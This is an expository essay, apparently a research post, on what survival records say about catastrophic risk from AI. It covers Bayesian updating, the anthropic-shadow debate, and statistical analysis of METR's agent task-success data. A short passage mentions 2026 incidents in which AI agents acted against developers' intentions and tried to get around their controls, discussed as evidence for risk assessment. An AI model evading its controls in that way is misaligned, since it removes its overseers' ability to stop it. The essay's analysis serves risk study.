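The simplest way to count years survived with older AI systems is to assume that their hazard was a fixed fraction f of the new systems' hazard λ, whatever the value of λ. The likelihood of surviving t years with the older systems is then exp(−fλt), so those years count as f × t years of experience with the new ones. If f is one tenth, ten safe years count as one. If the danger is absent below a level of capability that the older systems never reached, f is zero and the safe years provide no evidence about λ.

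We could also apply Laplace's rule to whole generations of AI, as Littlewood and Strigini do to development methods. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten safe generations of AI would leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next is unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini think the formula's assumptions are probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from the earlier ones in some important way. They point out that there is no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

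Zhao and colleagues studied how much testing a new version of a self-driving car needs after the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If we are certain that the new version is no more dangerous, it needs no further miles to support the safety claim made for the old one. It needs about 19 million miles if we are 99 percent sure, and about 170 million if we are 80 percent sure. The last figure is more than the new version would need from scratch if we had the same strong prior confidence in it as in the old one. Believing that a new system is probably no worse than a safe one is weaker than having good independent reasons to believe it is safe.

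Further safe operation of an old version of an autonomous vehicle can even lower the confidence we can justify in the new one. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, trace this to the worst-case prior, in which the cases where the old version is extremely safe are also those where the new one is worse. Evidence that the old version is safe makes those cases more probable.

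Their solution is a stronger assumption, which they call unconditional improvement. The new version must be at least as safe as the old one with some fixed probability, whatever the old version's true failure rate is. More experience with the old version then always helps, but if that probability is 95 percent, it can't guarantee more than 95 percent confidence in the new version before the new version has a record of its own.

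Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give an example in which the assumption is reasonable. An engineer adds an independent safety monitor to an existing system, so the new system should fail only in situations where the old one also failed. A more capable AI model, however, can do things its predecessor could not, so it may fail in new ways. The case for carrying over a safe record is therefore stronger for safeguards and familiar dangers than for dangers that depend on the new capabilities.

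### Predictable changes of mind

If survival lowers our estimate of the hazard, we can predict today that we will be less worried in four years if we are still here. That prediction is no reason to be less worried now, because Bayes' rule requires our present estimate to equal the average of all our possible future estimates, including those in futures where a catastrophe happens.

In the two-world example, the chance of surviving the first four years is 83 percent, and survival would lower the probability of the hard world from 50 to 40 percent. A catastrophe, which has a 17 percent chance, would raise that probability to 99 percent for any remaining observer. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the average is still 50 percent. We can't lower our estimate in advance because we don't yet know that we will survive.

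Some people should expect their estimate of the risk to rise before it falls. Suppose someone gives a 60 percent chance to AI crossing a dangerous threshold this decade, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it does, and no chance if it doesn't. Their overall estimate is 6 percent, but there is a 60 percent chance that AI will cross the threshold and the estimate will rise to 10 percent. Even then, catastrophe would probably not happen.

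Such changes have limits, however. If this person would put the risk at 50 percent once an AI had crossed the threshold, today's estimate should be 60 percent of 50 percent, or 30 percent, not 6 percent. Someone who expects AI to keep improving should therefore imagine the more capable systems now and ask how worried they would be. Waiting to see those systems in action makes sense only for evidence that could turn out either way.

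The same rule limits how often large changes should happen. People should give at most a 50 percent chance that their estimate will double, and at most a 10 percent chance that it will rise tenfold. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 percent must be at least 90 percent sure that they will never have good reason to raise it to 1 percent. But if an earlier estimate was a mistake, correcting it at once is better than staying close to it for consistency.

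### What incidents add

Surviving so far shows only that one event, a catastrophe, has not happened. The non-catastrophic incidents of 2026, in which AI agents acted in ways their developers had not intended, are a different kind of evidence, because such incidents can happen many times and people survive to study them.

Suppose that serious but survivable incidents happen on average twice a year if alignment is hard and once every two years if it is easy. If incidents occur independently, the likelihood of k incidents in a year is proportional to r^k × exp(−r), where r is the average number per year. Three incidents in one year would multiply the odds that alignment is hard by 4³ × exp(−1.5), or about 14. This would raise the probability that it is hard from 40 percent, the estimate after four years of survival, to 91 percent. A year with no incidents would instead lower it to 13 percent.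 With these invented rates, one year of incident data can change the estimate more than four years of survival did, in either direction.

As with survival, the result depends on exposure. If people used AI agents twice as much that year, we should expect twice as many incidents in both worlds, and the same three incidents would raise the probability of the hard world to only 68 percent. Reported incidents could also rise because developers get better at noticing them or more willing to publish them. And an incident can lower the future hazard if it leads developers to fix a fault that might have caused something worse.

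Safety researchers distinguish lagging indicators, such as accidents, from leading indicators, such as near misses. Bishop and colleagues say the major concern with leading indicators is how they relate to actual safety. For example, developers of self-driving cars record disengagements, in which a human driver takes over, but Zhao and colleagues argue that extrapolating the trend in disengagements is not a suitable basis for safety claims. Similarly, fewer minor incidents with AI agents would suggest a lower risk of catastrophe only if the two had related causes.

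The details of each incident also matter. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real danger. Counting both kinds of failure together can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to be cautious. For an AI agent that tries to get around its controls, a useful report would include which safeguards failed, what finally stopped the agent, and whether that would also have stopped a more capable one.

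## Does it matter that only survivors can look at the record?

So far we have treated survival as evidence that the hazard is low. One objection is that anyone who looks back will find that their own species survived, however high the hazard was, because extinction would have left no one to study the record. If survival is therefore not evidence about the hazard of extinction, it never changes the weights on the possible worlds and so never lowers the aggregate hazard.

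Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, illustrates the worry with a fishing net that has six-inch holes. If the net catches only fish longer than six inches, that is no evidence that the pond lacks small fish, because the net would not have caught them.

### The anthropic shadow

The astronomer Milan Ćirković gave a simple model of the problem in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, developed it further. Their title refers to the set of past catastrophes that no one could observe because they would have left no observers. ("Anthropic" here means "relating to observers" and has nothing to do with the AI company.)

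Suppose that a supervolcano had a probability P of erupting during some past period, and that humanity would survive an eruption with probability Q. People can exist today either because there was no eruption, which has probability 1 − P, or because there was one and humanity survived, which has probability PQ. The chance that people alive today have an eruption in their past is therefore

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

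If a catastrophe has a 50 percent probability (P) and the chance of surviving it is 10 percent (Q), survivors would estimate its probability from the record as 0.05/0.55, or about 9 percent. The true probability is 5.5 times as high. Ćirković and colleagues call this ratio the overconfidence parameter, and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero. They conclude that the historical record gives no information about the probability of an event that nobody could survive.

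If an asteroid 100 kilometres wide had hit the Earth in the last million years, nobody would be here to find the traces. The lack of such traces therefore does not show that these impacts are rare. The problem is smaller where other evidence exists. For example, astronomers can estimate the risk of a collision with a black hole from what they know about nearby space, without relying on the Earth's history.

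### Two ways around the bias

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence that survivorship could not distort. For some dangers, they could use other planets. If high-energy collisions in space often turned planets into black holes, we might expect to see this elsewhere in the solar system. But this doesn't work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space, because it would spread at the speed of light and we would see it only at the moment it destroyed us.

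Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions of space would last long enough for late-forming planets to produce observers, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. Using a model of planet formation, they ruled out an average time to destruction of less than 2.5 billion years with 95 percent confidence, and of less than 1.1 billion years with 99.9 percent confidence.

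This also limits the risk from particle accelerators. If nature produces the dangerous kind of collision at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do, accelerators add a risk of at most about one in a trillion a year.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years to bound the natural hazard of extinction. If the hazard were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would be about 10 percent. They therefore concluded that the hazard is almost certainly below the first rate and probably below the second. Using the two-million-year history of the genus *Homo* lowers the likely bound to 1 in 870,000 a year.

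They then asked whether survivorship could distort these results. Early humans may have needed a long time to develop the language, writing and science required to study their own past. If this development could happen by chance at any time, the bias is limited, and the likely bound less than doubles even if the development usually takes far longer than 200,000 years.

Our long record is evidence against a high hazard even though only survivors can look at it, because observers who arise despite a high hazard usually arise early. Suppose humans typically went extinct after a thousand years, while the step to becoming observers took a million years on average. The few who became observers would typically do so after about a thousand years, and would have only a short record to look back on.

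The exception is if humans need a fixed time to become observers. If they always needed 200,000 years, every observer would find at least that much history, whatever the hazard. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this is implausible because cultural development depends partly on chance. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern human behaviour became widespread in Europe only about 45,000 years ago. The bounds also agree with the extinction rates of other mammals, and our existence depends much less on their history.

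### How the two effects cancel

Thomas argues that we don't need to correct for the anthropic shadow. Long survival is evidence that potentially fatal events are rare. Given that we survived, the number of such events in our past is evidence that their true rate is higher than the observed one. These two effects cancel, so the observed rate is a good guide.

Suppose the chance of a supervolcanic eruption is either 10 or 50 percent per period, and we think the two are equally likely. Each eruption has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone. After ten periods, the survivors find evidence of exactly one eruption.

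| What we calculate | If the rate is 10% | If the rate is 50% | Which rate it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving ten periods | 38.9% | 0.25% | 10%, by 154 to 1 |
| Chance of one eruption, given survival | 9.9% | 38.6% | 50%, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Chance of surviving with one eruption | 3.9% | 0.10% | 10%, by 40 to 1 |
| Chance of one eruption, ignoring survival | 38.7% | 0.98% | 10%, by 40 to 1 |

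The second row shows the effect that worried Ćirković and colleagues. Even at the higher rate, survivors usually have few eruptions in their past, so finding only one is not evidence against that rate. Using this row alone gives the higher rate a probability of 79 percent. But the first row is also evidence, and combining the two gives 2.5 percent. Counting eruptions and ignoring survival gives the same answer.

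The cancellation is exact because the chance of surviving one eruption is 10 percent whichever rate is correct. Once we know how many eruptions there were, we learn nothing more about how often they happen from the fact that we survived.

Thomas says that using the factor of 5.5 as a correction is a form of base-rate neglect, like interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is. The factor compares a known eruption rate with what survivors should expect to find in their past, whereas we know what is in our past and want to infer the rate.

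If every eruption is fatal, survivors always find a record without eruptions, so the second row would be 100 percent for both rates. The only evidence left is that anyone survived. Thomas argues that this still counts by imagining Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill could have seen life on Earth end, so its survival is clearly evidence for her that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same facts about the Earth's history. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Neither fact is evidence about volcanoes, so Thomas concludes that life's survival is evidence for Jack too.

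The fishing example can also be changed to support this view. Suppose someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. Its large holes are then good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though the net could not have caught one. Whether we could have had different evidence does not affect what our evidence supports.

Thomas applies the same reasoning to the other two papers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues adjust for survivorship by taking it as given that humans lived long enough to become observers. But that survival is evidence of a low hazard, and including it restores their original bounds, even if becoming observers takes a fixed time. For vacuum decay, using all the evidence raises the 95 percent limit from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years.

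### Evidence from one's own existence

Thomas's argument works only if we can treat our own existence as evidence. *Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford, 2022) tests this with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times out of 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival is no evidence of which gun the player has, the player has no reason to prefer the same gun for a second round. But players who keep the same gun have about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, while those who switch have about a 1 in 1,000 chance, because they must use the dangerous gun once.

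Jonas Moss objected in the comments that we should calculate probabilities only among worlds where we could exist, but later withdrew the argument. The roulette case is a strong reason to count survival as evidence when making decisions, even for someone who finds it odd to be surprised at being alive.

Philosophers have proposed two main rules for using the fact that we exist. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, describe both:

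- The self-sampling assumption tells us to reason as if we were a random pick from some group of observers, called the reference class.
- The self-indication assumption tells us to favour hypotheses that make our existence more likely. It tends to favour universes with enormous populations, which many people find hard to accept.

In the comments on Rose's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), a forum post about Thomas's paper, Trammell tested both rules on a world with two periods. The risk of extinction after the first period is either 50 or 10 percent, with equal probability. For someone alive in the second period, both rules lower the probability of the higher risk to 36 percent. The ordinary update on survival gives the same answer, since 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) is about 0.36.

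The rules can give different answers in more complicated cases. Lukas Finnveden added a second planet with the same risk and found that self-sampling gives 39 percent while self-indication still gives 36 percent. Trammell attributes the gap to the doomsday argument, on which we should favour hypotheses with fewer observers because we would then be more likely to find ourselves among the early ones. Survival lowers the probability of the higher risk under both rules.

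The full anthropic shadow arises only if we assume that there are many inhabited planets and that our reference class includes only observers at our stage of history. Some planet would almost certainly have such observers whether the risk was high or low, so finding ourselves at this stage would leave the probability of the higher risk unchanged at 50 percent.

Crisford considers this reference class arbitrary and notes that it is unclear what "the same stage" would mean for aliens. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class does not affect the important conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question, which also counts against a class this narrow. Thomas prefers to avoid the choice by matching our beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, but admits that this is controversial. The shadow is therefore logically possible, but its assumptions are much harder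 to defend than the ordinary update.

### Failed predictions of the apocalypse

A related dispute concerns failed predictions of the end of the world. Ryan Briggs compared warnings about AI with religious prophecies of doom, which have always failed. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the blog Cold Button Issues, replies that we could never have seen such a prophecy come true, so for all we know doomsday preachers "may be great at their job".

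If Thomas is right, this is too strong. Suppose each of twenty independent prophecies had a 10 percent chance of coming true and killing everyone. The chance of surviving all twenty would be 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. Our survival is therefore some evidence that the prophets were less reliable than that, even though nobody could have survived to see a prophecy come true.

In the comments, one reader objected that if humanity had survived many real threats of extinction by luck, we would expect to find evidence of near misses, but scientists know of few or none. Another reader compared the situation to flipping a biased coin and painting a blue tile red if a catastrophe follows. Anyone who knows how many heads came up learns nothing more about the coin from the tile's colour. The blogger answered that people can see a red tile but not their own extinction, which is the difference between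 Jill and Jack that Thomas considers irrelevant.

There are better reasons not to be much reassured by failed prophecies. The blog post notes that warnings about AI may rest on better arguments, and that the record of religious predictions may be weak evidence about secular ones. Prophecies about divine judgment never tested whether advanced AI is dangerous. Briggs replied that he stood by his main point, that the case for AI risk closely resembles messianic prophecy. That resemblance might be a reason to check the arguments more carefully, but we can't infer the hazard from it.

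### What this changes for AI

For AI, the objection applies mainly to extinction. A catastrophe that killed several million people would leave billions of witnesses, so the lack of any record of one is ordinary evidence. People could also witness a permanent loss of control over AI if they survived and recognised it. In the model from *Anthropic Shadow*, a catastrophe with a 10 percent probability and a 90 percent chance of leaving observers has an overconfidence parameter of only 1.1. If observers are certain to survive, the parameter is 1, which means there is no bias.

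Even for extinction, the dispute makes little difference so far because the AI record is short. In the two-world example, four safe years lower the aggregate hazard only from 5.05 to 4.1 percent a year, and someone who accepted the full anthropic shadow would leave it at 5.05 percent. That difference is small compared with the disagreement about the starting probabilities.

The much longer record of human survival cannot fill the gap, whichever side is right. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limits do not generally apply to disasters that become possible only with new technology. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues likewise offer no guarantee about dangers our ancestors did not face, and mention artificial general intelligence as a possible future one. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) note that human extinction would require events that were either very improbable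 in the past or unprecedented, which makes any estimate deeply uncertain.

The dispute would matter more if we survived much longer alongside dangerous AI. After fifty safe years in the two-world example, the ordinary update gives an aggregate hazard of 0.17 percent a year, while someone who accepted the full anthropic shadow would still put the hazard of extinction at 5.05 percent a year.

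## Can data separate a truly falling hazard from a mixture of constant ones?

Proschan could tell a mixture from a truly falling hazard because each air conditioner could fail many times. The same method can't be applied to a catastrophe that ends human history, since it can happen only once. But AI agents fail at ordinary tasks every day, and researchers have fitted survival models to those failures.

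We can't infer the hazard of a catastrophe from how often an agent fails to fix programs, but the method used to study those failures is relevant here. Researchers found a hazard that seemed to fall, disagreed about whether the fall was real, and worked out what data could settle the question.

### Agents' tasks as survival data

The data come from METR, a non-profit research organisation that measures what AI models can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave 170 tasks, mostly in software, to AI agents and timed skilled people on most of them. The shortest took a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One of the longest was speeding up a program for testing trades, which took eight hours. Each agent tried each task about eight times, and each run counted as a success or a failure. Kwa and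 colleagues then fitted a curve to each agent's success rate:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task. The agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, which METR calls its 50 percent time horizon, and the slope β sets how quickly success drops as tasks get longer. This curve is log-logistic. For o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, h was about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

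To read the curve as survival data, we treat human working time as the clock and a failed task as a death. S(t) is then the chance that an agent gets through work that would take a person t minutes. The agent's own running time is usually shorter, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

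An ordinary survival study follows the same subjects over time and records when each one fails. METR records whether a run succeeded but not when it went wrong. Each task also has only one length, so the two-hour tasks are different tasks from the one-hour ones. This is like examining a different group of patients at each age, once, and noting how many are still alive.

### From a half-life to a falling hazard

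In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard for each minute a task would take a human. The 50 percent horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, is then a half-life. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

The constant-hazard model predicts that the 80 percent horizon will be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50 percent horizon. In METR's data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

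The constant-hazard model fit people less well than it fit AI agents. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than a fifth of those that took twelve hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would predict success on only 0.4 percent of those tasks. Ord's paper gives 6.25 percent, which understates the gap. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, but also that the human curve might combine people of different ability. He added in a footnote that the agents' curves could similarly combine easy and hard tasks, which would hide a constant hazard even if every task had one.

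In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape parameter k of a Weibull curve is below 1 when the hazard falls and above 1 when it rises. The fitted k was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Less than two weeks later, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have been decisive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler one.

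The difference matters most for very short and very long tasks. The next table shows what three shapes imply for an agent or person with a 50 percent horizon of two hours.

| Shape k | 80 percent horizon | Success on eight-hour tasks | 99 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 minutes | 6% | 104 seconds |
| 0.6 | 18 minutes | 20% | 6 seconds |
| 0.37 | 6 minutes | 31% | under a tenth of a second |

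The figures in the last column are unreliable because they extend a curve far beyond the task lengths that determine its shape. Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99 percent horizon at a twentieth of what the log-logistic curve gives, although the log-logistic fits slightly better overall. When METR compared several curves on tasks left out of the fit, these two did about equally well. To measure a 99 percent horizon directly, METR would need around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than its whole collection now holds.

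### One curve, several explanations

Even a perfectly measured survival curve would not show whether the hazard falls within a task. For example, a log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 can be written as h/(h + t), which is also the survival curve of the earlier gamma mixture with shape 1 and rate h. The curve could therefore come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, if those hazards vary across tasks according to that gamma distribution, which has a mean of 1/h per minute.

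*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of constant hazards can also produce any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less. The 80 percent horizon is 4^(−1/β) times the 50 percent horizon, where β is the slope, so the slope is at most 1 exactly when the 80 percent horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. Kwa and colleagues found ratios between a sixth and a quarter, which correspond to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. All of these curves could therefore have come from tasks that each have a constant hazard.

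A Weibull fit has the same weakness. Suppose each task has a cumulative hazard of z × (t/s)^k, where z is the task's frailty, or here its difficulty. For one family of frailty distributions, called positive stable, the average of exp(−z × u) over all tasks is exp(−u^a), where a is a number between 0 and 1 and a lower a means that tasks differ more. If we put (t/s)^k in place of u, the success rate over all tasks is

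S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^(k × a)).

This is another Weibull curve, but with shape k × a instead of k. A fitted shape of 0.6 could therefore come from identical tasks with a falling hazard (k = 0.6, a = 1), varied tasks with a constant hazard (k = 1, a = 0.6), or very varied tasks with a rising hazard (k = 2, a = 0.3). The human shape of 0.37 could be explained in the same three ways.

Since a cannot exceed 1, the fitted shape can be lower than the true shape but never higher. Zhao proves that this holds for any distribution of difficulty, as long as it is the same for tasks of every length. The slope of a log-logistic curve is also a lower limit on k. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, but a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53.

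A slope above 1 would be more informative, because it would rule out a constant or falling Weibull hazard within tasks. Zhao's estimates are above 1 for 15 of 32 models in METR's original data, but for only one of 20 in a later release with 228 tasks. Zhao gives no margins of error for these estimates.

There is good evidence that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at each model's repeated runs of each task. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, about 60 percent of these sets of runs would be unanimous (all successes or all failures), but 83 percent were. When Jonas Moss allowed tasks of equal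 length to differ in difficulty, in the forum post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, the 80 percent horizons changed by a factor of about ten.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI from the results of 26 models. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily with the logarithm of length outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A hazard measured per human minute would seem to drop in the flat range and rise again after it, even if the agents' reliability didn't change there.

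Performance also falls with task length at different rates in different kinds of work, so pooling them can mix a steep curve with a nearly flat one. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks and gave partial credit for unfinished ones. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

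### What a second run adds

Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all two-hour tasks. If it has a 50 percent chance on every task, it succeeds on two runs of the same task 25 percent of the time. If it always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the other half, it succeeds on both runs 50 percent of the time. Distinguishing these cases requires a second run of each task, because both cases give the same 50 percent success rate on a single run.

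Zhao shows how to get from this agreement to the shape of the hazard. For a task of difficulty z, one run succeeds with probability exp(−z × H₀(t)), where H₀ is the cumulative hazard of a task with a difficulty of 1. If the runs are independent, both succeed with probability exp(−2 × z × H₀(t)). That is also the chance of succeeding once on a task of the same difficulty but long enough to have twice the cumulative hazard. With a Weibull hazard, doubling H₀ means multiplying the length by 2^(1/k). This factor is the same for every z, so it survives averaging over all tasks:

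(chance that both runs succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t).

If k is 1, an agent should succeed at both of two one-hour tasks as often as it succeeds at one two-hour task. If k is 2, the single task with the same success rate as the pair is 1.4 hours long, and if k is 0.5, it is four hours long. Because S can be measured separately, we can find this matching length and solve for k.

The next table applies this to a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8. The first and last rows give the two extremes for comparison.

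| Two-hour tasks, 50 percent horizon of two hours | One run succeeds | Both runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks equally hard | 50% | 25% |
| Falling hazard, k = 0.8 | 50% | 33% |
| Constant hazard, k = 1 | 50% | 36% |
| Rising hazard, k = 2 | 50% | 43% |
| Each task always or never solved | 50% | 50% |

More agreement between runs points to a rising hazard because it implies larger differences between tasks, and these differences flatten the pooled curve. The larger they are, the steeper the curve for a single task must be to produce the observed pooled curve.

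A similar calculation works for longer series of runs. Zhao cites a study by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who found that the horizon for one run to succeed is 2.33 times the horizon for four runs to all succeed, on average across models in METR's original data. Under the Weibull model this ratio is 4^(1/k), so k would be about 1.6.

Inferring the direction of the hazard doesn't require the Weibull formula. If the average hazard never rises as a task goes on, doubling the task's length at most doubles its cumulative hazard, so the length at which the cumulative hazard doubles must be at least twice the original. If that length is reliably less than twice the original, the average hazard must rise somewhere.

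These conclusions depend on several assumptions. The runs must be independent once we know the task. If a server fault spoils a whole batch of runs, their outcomes will agree more than they should, and the hazard will seem to rise when it doesn't. The spread of difficulty must also be the same at every length. This assumption would fail if, for example, long tasks were more often impossible for reasons unrelated to their length.

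Errors in the human times can also bias the estimate of k. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Zhao shows that random errors of the usual kind lower the estimate, so they would tend to hide a rising hazard. Selecting tasks by their results can cause a larger bias. In one of Zhao's examples, dropping tasks that all models or no models solve makes a constant hazard appear to fall, with an estimated k of about 0.6.

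The last assumption is the hardest to defend. To treat k as a fact about what happens during a task, we must assume that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption.

### Is the start of a long task like a short task?

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 50 percent of two-hour tasks. Under the prefix assumption, it gets through the first hour of a two-hour task 80 percent of the time, so it must get through the second hour in 62.5 percent of the attempts that reach it. The cumulative hazard is 0.22 in the first hour and 0.47 in the second, so the hazard rises.

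But the first hour of a two-hour task may be harder than a one-hour task, perhaps because the agent has more material to read. If the agent gets through that hour only 65 percent of the time, it gets through the second hour 77 percent of the time. The cumulative hazards for the two hours are then 0.43 and 0.26, so the hazard falls. Both accounts give the same success rates at the end of the task.

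Zhao proves that if end-of-task results are compatible with the prefix assumption, which treats every short task as the start of a longer one, no statistic calculated from them can show that the assumption is false. The results are compatible as long as success falls with task length, because we can then draw one survival curve through them. More data of this kind would not help, so testing the assumption requires observing runs partway through.

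Zhao did this with chains of simple arithmetic. Each step multiplies the previous number by a value from one list and adds a value from another, and a program can check every step. A 24-step chain was identical to the first 24 steps of a 48-step chain. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length.

In the pilot, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87 percent) when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 (72 percent) when the task continued to 48 steps. It did worse on the longer version of 65 chains, equally well on 18 and better on 17. The cumulative hazard over the first 24 steps, calculated from the overall success rates, rose from 0.14 to 0.33.

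Three further experiments with new chains gave the same result. One used a different open model, gpt-oss-20b, with chains of 48 and 96 steps. Its success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer task. With Qwen3-8B, most of the drop in success came at the end of the steps that the shorter and longer tasks shared. In one experiment, the chance of going wrong between steps 19 and 24 was 1.8 percent when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4 percent when it continued.

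Zhao then changed one part of the prompt at a time to find the cause. On Qwen3-8B, the longer task lowered success on the shared steps by 9.5 points in this experiment. Longer lists of numbers lowered it by 11.5 points, although they added only 144 tokens (pieces of text) to the prompt. Asking for more steps lowered it by 1.3 points, and an extra instruction in the shorter version offset 3.3 points of the loss. The longer lists also led the model to write longer answers, so the experiment can't show whether the errors came from difficulty finding the right number or from reasoning at greater length. On gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the loss.

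The experiments also tested whether the hazard rises within a run, without relying on the prefix assumption. If the average hazard never rises, the chance of getting through 48 steps is at least the square of the chance of getting through 24 in the same task. In the pilot, the chance of getting through 48 steps was below that square by about 0.5 on average, so for at least some chains the hazard was higher in the second half. Pooling different tasks did not cause this rise. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, with the correct starting number, its error rate returned to about what it had been on short chains.

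This evidence comes from two small models on one artificial task, and an agent fixing software may behave differently. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that agents' measured hazard also accelerates during a run, and that performance can collapse within sixteen self-directed steps. We do not yet know whether longer tasks in METR's collection have harder beginnings.

### METR's runs, analysed again

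Zhao applied the two-run method to both public releases of METR's data, varying which tasks and runs to include and how to weight them. No usable estimate of k was reliably below 1. So once the method allows for differences between tasks, the data don't support the falling hazard that persuaded Ord, though they don't rule it out.

For the strongest models, with 50 percent horizons of at least 100 minutes, the estimates point towards a rising hazard. For GPT-5, k is about 3.7 in the earlier data and 2.2 in the later. How many of these models have a k reliably above 1 depends on which data Zhao used:

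| Data used | Earlier release | Later release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from runs launched at different times | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks on which people were timed | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The analysis in the second row guards against faults that affect a whole batch of runs. The analysis in the third row excludes tasks for which experts guessed how long a human would take. Without those tasks, the result disappears in the later release. Zhao suggests that the mix of tasks or errors in the times might explain this, but could not establish which.

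An anonymous paper under review, *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, independently reached a similar conclusion. According to Zhao, it uses repeated runs to estimate the spread of difficulty without assuming a particular formula, and finds corrected shapes above 1. It too assumes that difficulty does not change with length, and acknowledges that this cannot be tested with METR's data.

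If difficulty grows with length, the corrected shape is too high. Suppose the hazard within a task has shape k, but the difficulty of the whole task grows as its length to the power b. The shape estimated from end-of-task results is then k + b. A corrected shape of 1.6 could come from a constant hazard (k = 1) with b = 0.6, or even from a falling hazard with k = 0.8 and b = 0.8.

Zhao's arithmetic chains show this kind of error. In one comparison, the anonymous paper's method gave a shape of 7.45 from end-of-task results and 4.20 from steps within long tasks. The size of the gap is uncertain because the method tended to overestimate in simulations. But the end-of-task results also gave a steeper shape in all four other comparisons.

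So METR's data do not show whether the hazard falls, stays level or rises as an agent works through a task. The pooled curve is still the right one for predicting how often an agent will succeed on a random task of a given length, but it is a poor guide to what would make the agent more reliable. If the hazard rises during each task, splitting a long task in two and checking the result in between may help, as it did with the arithmetic chains, but if some tasks are simply harder than others, splitting them will not make the hard ones easy.

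### True and spurious duration dependence

Economists have long faced the same problem with unemployment. People who have been out of work longer are less likely to find a job in the next month. Long unemployment may itself hurt their chances, for example because their skills fade or employers become suspicious. Or the people who are easiest to employ may find jobs first. Economists call the first explanation true duration dependence and the second spurious.

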